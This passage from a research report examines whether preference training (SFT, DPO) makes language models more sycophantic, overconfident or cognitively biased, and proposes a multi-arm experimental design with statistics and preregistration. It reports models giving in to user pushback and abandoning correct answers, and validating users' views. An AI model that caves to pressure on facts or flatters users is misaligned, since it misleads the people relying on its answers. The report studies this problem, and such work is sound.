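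Yao and colleagues argue that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. They tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models on multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each option directly from the model's output.

*Deference* is a model shifting its answer towards a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model did this, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Tuning often made these effects larger but rarely changed which remarks had the larger effect. In ten comparisons between pairs of remarks, repeated across models and datasets, the same remark had the larger effect in the base model and its final tuned version in 196 of 200 cases.

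Some of this deference has little to do with social influence. The neutral remark "One of the listed options is B" also raised the probability of B, by at least half as much as a professor's endorsement did. A language model tends to repeat what it has just read, and a test that only counts changed answers would record this repetition as sycophancy.

*Capitulation* is abandoning an answer after the user objects to it. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The finished models usually abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly. This is good evidence for claim 1, but the effect of each tuning stage differs between model families. The capitulation rate grew with each stage in OLMo-2, while in Tülu 3 it was highest after SFT, and DPO lowered it.

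Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked more closely at the stages, using three small models whose developers had published a checkpoint from each one. They ran three tests:

- **SycEval** measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user argues against it.
- **The opinion test**, from Perez and colleagues, measures how often a model sides with the views of a user who has described their background and beliefs. A neutral model would score 50%.
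- **ELEPHANT** measures how often a model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing when giving advice.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
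| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others. The average change across all nine was a rise of 0.3 points. This is strong evidence that sycophancy in these models does not come mainly from preference training. The largest rise after SFT, from 81.8% to 93.5% in OLMo 3's opinion score, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards.

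Of the three tests, only SycEval has correct answers, so it comes closest to measuring agreement with a false belief. On that test, all three finished models were less sycophantic than their base models, which counts against claim 1. This result also seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, whose base models mostly stood by their answers. The results may differ because SycEval's users give reasons and citations, and a base model might follow an argument but ignore a bare "Are you sure?" Yang and colleagues also had to filter out many malformed replies from the base models.

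The results are better evidence about preference training in general than about human raters, because language models did much of the work that raters once did. For Tülu 3, a GPT model judged the pairs, and for OLMo 3, a language model either judged them or wrote both answers. Human preferences may also have entered earlier, through the SFT data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that commercial models wrote much of that data and had themselves been through preference training. A sycophantic habit that came from one company's raters could therefore reach another company's model through example answers.

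Yang and colleagues also scored the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that could make a model more or less sycophantic, then measured how strongly each dataset produced it. SFT data and preference data scored similarly per example, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, so SFT data had the higher total score. Comparing totals may understate the influence of preference data, because DPO learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. In all three model families, the chosen answers scored as more sycophantic than the rejected ones.

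### A rise in sycophancy without sycophantic labels

A different test on the same OLMo 3 checkpoints gave a much larger effect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, and followed each answer with one of 11 short challenges, such as "I think you are wrong. Correct yourself." The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

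The rise from 12% to 32% is also much larger than SycEval's 3.3-point rise when both are measured in log-odds. The first is a rise of 1.24, and SycEval's, from 60.5% to 63.8%, is 0.14. The same stage of training on the same model evidently had a large effect on how the model responded to one kind of pressure and a small effect on how it responded to another.

Blank and colleagues then varied the preference labels, which is the most direct test of claim 3 in this report. In half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the chosen answer always came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The developers expected the large model's answers to be better. When Blank and colleagues trained the SFT model on these pairs alone, it gave in to 35% of challenges. When they trained it with the chosen and rejected answers swapped, it gave in to 0.6%.

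So the direction of the labels caused the rise, yet even a careful auditor would have seen no sign that they favoured sycophancy. Only 4% of OLMo 3's preference examples had more than one turn, and almost none of those involved a user disputing a fact. When exactly one of two answers endorsed a user's premise, that answer was chosen 87.3% of the time if the premise was true and only 10.6% if it was false.

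Blank and colleagues propose as an explanation that DPO makes a model more like the source of the chosen answers and less like the source of the rejected ones. Qwen3-32B gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the trained model acquired this tendency from answers on unrelated subjects. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Filtering out the 60,000 most suspect answer pairs did not help.

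This complicates the use of sycophancy as evidence about human raters. Claims 1 to 3 hold for this model and behaviour, with the SFT checkpoint as the baseline, even though no rater made an error of judgment. A rise in a behaviour during preference training can come from a habit that accompanies good answers, even if the rise disappears when the labels are reversed. To show that human errors are responsible, an experimenter would have to change only the labels that raters got wrong.

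DPO slightly reduced capitulation in the official version of Tülu 3, whose preference pairs came from a mixed pool of models. When Blank and colleagues instead used the two Qwen models to rewrite the answers to the same prompts, DPO more than doubled capitulation from its level after SFT.

Instructions to an automated judge can have a smaller effect of the same kind. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from a language model that followed written criteria. Some criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness or social harmony, and matching criteria played them down. After 1,000 training steps, versions trained with the first set of criteria agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained with the second. The researchers had picked values that were likely to increase sycophancy, and values picked at random increased it in some cases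 and reduced it in others.

None of these experiments supports claim 4, because they don't compare the model with human raters on the same questions.

### Overconfidence

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. It is overconfident if they are right less often. Confidence can mean how certain an answer sounds or the probability the model assigns to it. A model may assign 99% probability to an answer and still write "I'm not sure", or assign a low probability and sound certain.

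Evidence about human labels mostly concerns how answers are worded. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers overlooked most of the errors in authoritative answers, so they would probably reward a confident tone more than it deserves. But they were marking faults, and the experiment didn't test how their judgments would affect a reward model or a model trained with it.

Preference training can make a model's probabilities overconfident even if raters don't favour a confident tone. Suppose the starting model assigns 60% to its favoured answer on each question in a set and is right on 60% of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that raters prefer that answer 60% of the time, because they are about as well informed as the model. At an optimisation strength of 5, the two-answer formula raises the odds of that answer from 1.5 to 11.4. The trained model now assigns it 92%,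 but is still right on only 60% of the questions.

Even when raters' uncertainty is reasonable, training can overshoot by turning a modest majority among them into near-certainty in the model. This would not require any systematic error by the raters.

Yao and colleagues found a change of this kind in real models. They measured the log-odds lead of each model's favoured answer over the runner-up before any user had expressed an opinion. Tuning multiplied the median lead by about two to twenty. In the released models, the median probability of the favoured answer ranged from 0.89 to 1.0, well above the share of questions they got right. Accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four datasets, and by up to 17 points on TruthfulQA.

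The lead grew during both SFT and DPO in OLMo-2 and Tülu 3, the two families with separate checkpoints. That supports claim 2 for this kind of firmness, though SFT caused part of the rise. Yao and colleagues say they measured firmness, not calibration, which would require comparing probability with accuracy across many levels of confidence. Their result fits earlier reports they cite, including OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, that tuning worsens base models' calibration on multiple-choice questions.

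The main experiments covered models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so the results may not apply to a large model that reasons before it answers. The experiments also provide no evidence about claims 3 and 4, because nobody changed the labels or measured how confident the raters were.

A model can look less sycophantic than it is if it is very confident in its answers. Suppose a correct answer leads a wrong one by 1 in log-odds, and a user's remark shifts the log-odds by 2 towards the wrong one. The model changes its answer. If tuning raises the lead to 5 and the effect of the remark to 3, the model keeps its answer, even though the remark now influences it more. A larger lead also makes the model less likely to abandon a wrong answer when a user correctly points out the mistake.

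That protection often fails in conversation. When the remark "I think the answer is X" came before the question, the tuned models gave the wrong answer X on 12% to 52% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. When the remark came after their answer, they switched to X on 61% to 100% of these questions. OLMo-2's tuned versions changed every one of the answers they had been most confident in. A model can therefore be overconfident in an answer and still change it when a user disagrees.

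## How should a paired before-and-after experiment be designed?

None of the experiments above trained the same starting model twice on real raters' judgments of fallacious answers, once with the original labels and once with the raters' mistakes corrected. A small laboratory could do this with an open model of about 7 billion parameters. It would ask the starting model a set of questions, train copies of it on different preference labels, and then ask every copy the same questions.

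### One starting checkpoint, several sets of labels

An *arm* is a group of training runs that use the same labels. Every arm should start from the same checkpoint, taken after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developers of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 publish their SFT checkpoints, which saves a lot of computing. In the cross-tuning experiment, Itzhak and colleagues needed 5 days on four A40 graphics processors to fine-tune OLMo once, and 10 days for T5. A laboratory could instead start from a base model, as Horter and colleagues did, but preference training would then also have to teach the model to answer questions, and that could affect its bias score too.

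If the two arms start from different checkpoints, they could end up different even if their labels are the same. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment in which two OLMo-2 checkpoints with the same architecture and size learned from identical stored answers with identical random rewards. One improved more on average, and its results varied more.

Each question needs three possible answers. For the Linda problem, they might be "bank teller" (the normative answer), "feminist bank teller" (the biased answer) and "bank teller who collects stamps". Choosing either of the last two violates the conjunction rule, but nothing in Linda's description suggests stamps, so no known bias predicts the last answer. With five comparisons per training question, the experimenter can set the label bias rate in steps of 20 percentage points.

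| Arm | Labels | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | The normative answer wins all five comparisons | Practice on these questions raises the bias whatever the labels are |
| Biased, 20% and 40% | The biased answer wins one or two of five | Even a minority of biased labels raises the bias |
| Biased, 60% and 80% | The biased answer wins three or four of five | A biased majority does no harm |
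| Arbitrary error, 60% and 80% | The stamp collector wins three or four of five | Any consistent error in the labels makes the model more prone to the bias |
| Unrelated | Ordinary preference data on other subjects | Preference training raises the bias through a change of style or format |
| Human | Raters' own choices between normative and biased answers | The effect needs labels that an experimenter invented |

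The arbitrary error in the control arm should be chosen carefully. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) corrupted training labels by replacing correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. On a question that invites a bias, that answer will often be the biased one, so this method would reward the bias in the control arm too.

Changing the answers at random would not work either, because random errors harm training less than systematic ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports good results on mathematics after random changes to 60% of the answers. The arbitrary errors therefore need a pattern of their own, such as an irrelevant hobby in every conjunction problem. The starting model should also make these errors fairly often, because Egashira and colleagues found that rewarded phrases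 could disappear if the model rarely used them.

The experiment needs the arm with unrelated data because a model's score can change a great deal even when the training signal carries no information. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 improved little or got worse. Some researchers think the model had memorised the test, while others point to a detail of the algorithm that reinforces the model's existing behaviour. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also cites work that attributes such gains partly to flaws in evaluation and finds that random rewards can make reasoning worse. A laboratory can use the arm with unrelated data to detect a similar effect without settling its cause, and should preferably test a second model family as well.

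The arm trained on unrelated data should match the other arms in the number of comparisons, the length of the answers and any extra rewards. Horter and colleagues' training added 2 points for a readable choice of A or B and gave −2 for anything else. The bonus alone is larger than the reward gap of 1.10 that their labels should have produced. If the unrelated arm lacked these extra rewards, it would differ from the others in more than its labels.

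In the human arm, raters compare the same written answers that the other arms use. The normative arm then serves as the control, because the two arms differ only in the labels that the raters got wrong. The raters should also judge the test questions, because testing claim 4 (that the model overshoots its raters) requires comparing the model and the raters on the same questions. If five people judge each of 1,000 training questions and ten judge each of 400 test questions, the laboratory needs 9,000 judgments, which would cost £5,400 at the £0.60 a pair that Hosking and colleagues paid.

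### Measuring the reward gap before optimisation

The laboratory should train and examine the reward models before training any language model. If 60% of labels favour the biased answer, the reward model should score that answer 0.405 higher on average than the alternative, and if 80% do, 1.386 higher. A gap near zero on new questions would mean that the reward model had not learned the raters' preference in a way that generalises. The laboratory could then learn nothing about optimisation from finding no change in the language model's bias.

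The all-normative arm has no finite target gap, because unanimous labels imply infinite log-odds. The 20% arm, whose gap should be −1.386, is a fairer comparison for the 80% arm.

A reward model might also have learned to prefer longer or more confident answers. To check for a length preference, the experimenter can score some pairs in which the biased answer is longer and others in which it is shorter. If the score gap between biased and unbiased answers changes sign from one set to the other, length explains more of the gap than the fallacy does.

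The two-answer formula then predicts the effect of optimisation. The next table assumes that the starting model gives the biased answer to each question 50% of the time.

| Label bias rate | Predicted rate at β = 1 | At β = 2 | At β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 30.8% | 11.6% |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 80% | 80% | 94.1% | 99.9% |

These three strengths make a good test because the model should match its raters at β = 1 and overshoot them at β = 2 and 5. The corresponding drift penalties are 1, 0.5 and 0.2. These predictions hold only if the rewards keep their original scale, so a laboratory that uses group relative policy optimisation should turn off the step that divides rewards by their spread within each group.

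The experimenter should save about ten intermediate checkpoints in each run and record how far each has diverged from the starting model. Bias can rise at some optimization strengths and fall at others, which a single final measurement would miss. The checkpoints also allow a fairer comparison, because the experimenter can compare the arms at equal divergence even if the unrelated data moves the model only half as far as the biased labels do.

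### Writing the test questions

Each test question needs two versions that differ only in the element meant to trigger the bias. In the Linda problem, the neutral version would replace the description of her politics with an equally long description of her garden and commute. Malberg and colleagues generate the details of a scenario once and copy them into both versions, so an anchoring pair differs by a single sentence.

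A third version can include a change that should not affect anyone's judgment. Tjuatja and colleagues did this with typing errors and scrambled letters in a set of 2,578 question pairs. If training makes a model react more strongly to misspellings as well as to stereotypes, the model has become more sensitive to wording in general.

Famous problems should be reworded, because a model may have read the original together with its solution. Researchers can check for this by giving the model the first part of a problem and seeing whether it can reproduce the rest. If it can complete the original description of Linda, for example, the test should describe a different person. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 60% of each problem, could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems in the mathematics test on which random rewards had helped it, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious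 Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise links gains from incorrect rewards to models retrieving memorised strings.

Questions that differ only in the names they use aren't independent. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, wrote 220 templates with psychologists and filled each in 25 ways to make 5,500 scenarios. The 25 versions of one template share a structure, so a model that misreads one will probably misread most of them. For a 400-question test, 200 templates filled in twice each are better than 20 templates filled in 20 times each.

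Both versions of a question should also contain the same amount of detail. Knipper and colleagues varied the amount of detail and found that adding more reduced most biases, by up to 14.9%, but increased overattribution by up to 8.8%. Overattribution is the tendency to explain behaviour by character instead of circumstances.

The order of the options should vary too. Malberg and colleagues reversed it in a random half of their tests, and Itzhak and colleagues used every possible order (six when there are three options) in their decoy and certainty tests. The starting model and the trained model should get each question with its options in the same order or orders, so that order can't explain a difference between them.

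To find out how far a bias spreads, the laboratory needs test questions at increasing distance from the training data. The nearest questions put new details into the training templates, and the next nearest use new templates for the same biases. The furthest test biases absent from training, such as the gambler's fallacy for a model trained on the conjunction fallacy and base-rate neglect. If a model has only learned which option to choose in a familiar template, its answers should change only on the nearest questions.

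An experimenter may want to drop some of the questions that the starting model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, because they leave little room for change. The experimenter should use one set of sampled answers to select the questions and a separate set to measure "before" accuracy. Otherwise, keeping questions that the model happened to get right would inflate the "before" accuracy, and accuracy would fall afterwards even if training did nothing.

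Somebody should read every question, which is feasible for a set of 400. Malberg and colleagues checked 300 of their 30,000 questions by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the test.

### Comparing like with like

Researchers usually score a base model by the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, and a chat model by its written reply. A difference between their scores could come from the models or from the scoring methods.

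The methods can disagree even about a single model. *Look at the Text* (2024) gives an example where Llama2-7b-Chat assigned the highest first-token probability to one option and then chose another in its written answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities badly misrepresent the written answers of instruction-tuned models. The probabilities also depended more on prompt format and favoured particular options more than the written answers did. One likely reason is that a chat model tends to begin with a phrase such as "Based on the description", so the probability of "A" or "B" as the first token describes a reply it would hardly ever write.

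Adjusting the probabilities can also change the result. Itzhak and colleagues divided each answer's probability after the question by its probability after the bare prompt "Answer:". Suppose a base model gives option 1 a probability of 20% after the question and 10% after the bare prompt, and gives option 2 30% and 20%. Option 2 is more probable after the question, but option 1 has the higher adjusted score, 2 against 1.5.

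Starting from an SFT checkpoint avoids the worst of this problem, because both the starting model and the trained model can write a reply. Some of it remains because preference training can make replies longer or more cautious. Measuring what SFT contributed also requires testing the base model.

The experimenter should use the same template and the same scoring for every model, and should run the test in two ways. In the first, every model gets the same plain-text prompt, and the experimenter compares the total probabilities of the complete answers, which also works for base models. In the second, the SFT checkpoint and all the trained models get the same chat template, and the experimenter reads their replies. A before-and-after comparison should never mix results from the two tests.

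Every model should also see the same format examples. A few arbitrary examples made the base Mistral model look as biased as its tuned version. The examples should concern choices unrelated to the test, such as the colour of a shirt, and the experimenter should run the test with and without them.

Refusals and unclear replies need their own category. Itzhak and colleagues left out a small number of unclear answers, while Tjuatja and colleagues repeated each question until they got a valid answer. Malberg and colleagues found surprisingly little bias in the smallest Llama model they tested, but it failed to choose an option in 33% of cases.

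Suppose a model gives 50 normative and 50 biased answers before training, then 30 normative answers, 45 biased answers and 25 refusals afterwards. The biased share of all replies falls from 50% to 45%, but the biased share of actual choices rises from 50% to 60%. Reporting all three counts lets readers see both changes. It also lets them calculate that, if the model had been forced to choose instead of refusing, the biased share would have been between 45% and 70%.

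Finally, the experimenter should test each model with and without written reasoning. Horter and colleagues allowed at most 15 tokens per answer, so they measured quick choices. Malberg and colleagues let each model reason freely, then used a second prompt to extract its choice. Tjuatja and colleagues also tried written explanations and found they made little difference to survey answers. Explanations could make a large difference on the conjunction fallacy, because a model that writes out the rule may then apply it. If bias rises only in quick answers, users who ask for an explanation may never see the increase.

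Extracting a choice from free text introduces errors. Knipper and colleagues use a program that looks for mentions of each option and for positive or negative words nearby. Such a program could easily misread "The feminist bank teller sounds right, but she cannot be more probable". Two people should check the extracted choices for a few hundred replies without knowing which arm each reply came from.

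### Testing a change in paired answers

Suppose the test has 400 questions that can elicit a bias, and the experimenter records one answer to each from the starting model and one from a trained model. For simplicity, assume that every wrong answer reflects that bias.

| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| Right before training | 130 | 70 |
| Wrong before training | 40 | 160 |

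The starting model got 200 questions right and the trained model got 170, so accuracy fell from 50% to 42.5%. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, considers only the 110 answers that changed. If training had no overall effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and the numbers would be close to 55 and 55. The test statistic is

(70 − 40)² / (70 + 40) = 900 / 110 = 8.2

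A value this large would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.004).

Keeping the pairs together makes the test more sensitive in this example. Comparing 50% with 42.5% as if the two models had answered different sets of 400 questions would give a p-value of 0.03. The benefit depends on how many answers change. If 140 had gone from right to wrong and 110 from wrong to right, accuracy would have fallen by the same 7.5 points, but the statistic would be only 3.6 (p ≈ 0.06).

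Many of these changes may have nothing to do with training. If a model has an even chance of getting each question right, about 200 of its 400 answers will change between right and wrong when someone asks again. The experimenter should therefore sample each question many times and compare the average rates. Tjuatja and colleagues took 50 samples per question, and Horter and colleagues took 10. McNemar's test can then be a simple check on one sample chosen in advance.

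All these calculations treat the 400 questions as independent. If they came from 20 templates with 20 versions each, and results within a template had a correlation of 0.2, the 400 questions would provide only as much information as 83 independent ones. The test statistic would shrink from 8.2 to about 1.7, a value chance could easily produce. When there are few templates, the template should be the unit of analysis.

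A fall in accuracy on questions that invite the bias could mean that the model has become more biased or that it has become worse at everything. Comparing those questions with their neutral versions helps distinguish the two. Suppose training raised accuracy on the neutral versions from 60% to 70%, while accuracy on the questions that invite the bias fell from 50% to 42.5%. The gap grew from 10 points to 27.5, so the bias score rose by 17.5 points. The gap in log-odds also grew, from 0.41 to 1.15, so the choice of scale doesn't change the conclusion here.

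The precision of the 17.5-point estimate depends on how many neutral answers changed. If 60 went from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong, and changes in the answers to the two versions of a question were unrelated, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11 to 24 points.

Subtracting one change from another in this way is called *difference-in-differences*. Itzhak and colleagues used it to compare bias scores between base and tuned models. An experiment with several arms can also compare the change in the bias score between arms. Suppose the score rises by 17.5 points with 60% biased labels, rises by 5 points with unrelated data and falls by 6 points with normative labels. The biased labels then add 12.5 points relative to preference training on other subjects, and 23.5 points relative to the same training with correct labels.

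Experimenters should keep the plus or minus signs of bias scores when averaging them, because averaging absolute values can make random answers look like systematic bias. Malberg and colleagues included a simulated model that answered at random. Its signed scores correctly averaged zero, but their absolute values averaged 0.54, higher than for any of the 20 real models.

### Training runs as the unit of evidence

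The p-value of 0.004 indicates that this particular trained model probably does worse than its starting model on questions of this kind, but not that the labels made it worse, because another run with the same labels might have turned out differently. In the cross-tuning experiment, changing the *seed*, a number that determines the order of the training data and other random choices, was enough to reverse the sign of a bias.

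For claims about the effect of training, the sample size is the number of training runs, so adding questions doesn't increase it. With 40,000 questions and one run per arm, the experimenter would know each trained model's bias almost exactly but still have a sample size of one per arm. Each run should use its own seed for both the reward model and the language model. In the human arm, each run can also use labels from a different random group of raters, so that the result doesn't depend on a few individuals.

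The number of runs needed depends on how much their results vary. Itzhak and colleagues published bias scores for three seeds in each of four combinations of model and data. The standard deviation between seeds averaged about 0.10, or 10 percentage points, across all 32 biases, and ranged from 0.00 for some biases to 0.46 for one. Overall scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had a standard deviation of 0.01 or less, so anyone using such a test to judge the stability of training would badly underestimate how much biases vary.

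The next table shows how many runs are needed in each of two arms for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| True difference between the arms | Runs per arm if the standard deviation is 10 points | If it is 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 points | 12 | 42 |
| 23.5 points | 5 | 13 |
| 46 points | 3 | 5 |

The last row gives the difference that Horter and colleagues found between evenly split labels and labels that were 75% biased. Three runs per arm would have been enough to confirm an effect that large. With a standard deviation of 10 points, three runs per arm have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 31 points, but would miss a 20-point difference more often than not. Realistic labels may well have a smaller effect than that.

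The 10-point figure comes from supervised fine-tuning, and preference training may vary more or less. A pilot with a few seeds would give only a rough estimate of that variation for any single bias. If three runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from about 5 to 63 points. Combining the estimates for several biases would narrow this range.

By contrast, 400 test questions are about right. If 27.5% of answers change, as in the example, detecting a net fall of 7.5 percentage points with 80% probability takes about 380 independent questions.

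A small laboratory could run the whole experiment. Horter and colleagues estimate that training one reward model and one language model takes about 36 hours on two A10s, which are modest graphics processors. The laboratory could run 12 seeds for each of the five most important arms (normative, 60% biased, 60% arbitrary error, unrelated and human) and 5 seeds for each of the other four, making 80 runs at one optimisation strength. Testing the normative and 60% biased arms at two more strengths, with 5 seeds each, would bring the total to 100 runs, which would take about 38 days on eight A10s. Answers with written reasoning would take longer, because the estimate is for replies of at most 15 tokens.

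### Several biases, and a plan published in advance

An experimenter who tests eight biases separately at the 5% level has a 34% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent and training has no effect. With 30 biases, the chance is 79%. The simplest protection is to choose one main outcome in advance, such as the average change in the bias score over all the biases in the training data.

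For results on individual biases, the Holm method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The example's p-value of 0.004 would pass as the smallest of eight, where the threshold is 0.006, but not as the smallest of 30, where the threshold is 0.0017. The same corrections apply to p-values from comparisons between arms.

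*Preregistration* means publishing the plan before seeing the results. It matters here because the experimenter has many defensible choices. With ten checkpoints, three optimisation strengths, two scales, two ways of reading answers and several treatments of refusals, someone could find a rise or a fall in bias in almost any set of runs. The plan should specify the main combination of these choices, the number of seeds, the questions, the grounds for excluding a reply or a failed run, and the smallest change that would matter in practice. The experimenter can still report other combinations if they are labelled as exploratory.

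The plan should also include the measured reward gaps. The experimenter can publish these, with a prediction for each arm, after training the reward models but before optimising any language model. A rise in bias is much stronger evidence if the experimenter predicted it than if someone explained it afterwards.

### Reading the results

The next table shows what possible results would imply for the four claims about amplification. A "rise" means an increase that appears across seeds on the measure named in the plan.

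| Result | Claim 1: bias rises | Claim 2: in preference training | Claim 3: because of the labels | Claim 4: model overshoots raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias rises in the human arm but not in the normative or unrelated arms | Supported | Supported | Supported for these raters | Depends on the raters' own rate |
| The same, and sampled answers are biased more often than the raters' choices on the same questions | Supported | Supported | Supported for these raters | Supported |
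| The same, but the model exceeds its raters only when it always gives its likeliest answer | Supported | Supported | Supported for these raters | Not supported |
| Bias rises with 60% and 80% biased labels but not with human labels | Supported for invented labels | Supported for invented labels | Supported for invented labels | Not supported for real raters |
| Bias rises about equally in every arm, including the normative one | Supported | Supported | Contradicted | Any excess does not come from the labels |
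| The biased answer also becomes more common in the arbitrary error arm | Supported | Supported | Wrong labels matter, but they need not favour the bias | Open |
| Bias rises from the base model to the SFT checkpoint and no further in the human arm | Supported | Contradicted | Contradicted | Any excess was there before preference training |
| Bias falls in the human arm but the model stays above its raters | Contradicted, unless it is still above the base model | Contradicted | Contradicted | Above the raters, but not amplified by them |
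| Bias rises only on questions from the training templates | Supported for those templates | Supported for those templates | Supported for those templates if the normative arm shows no rise | Test on those templates only |
| No arm changes, and the reward gaps are near zero | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| No arm changes, although the reward gaps clearly favour the biased answer | Contradicted at these strengths | Contradicted at these strengths | No rise to explain | Not supported |
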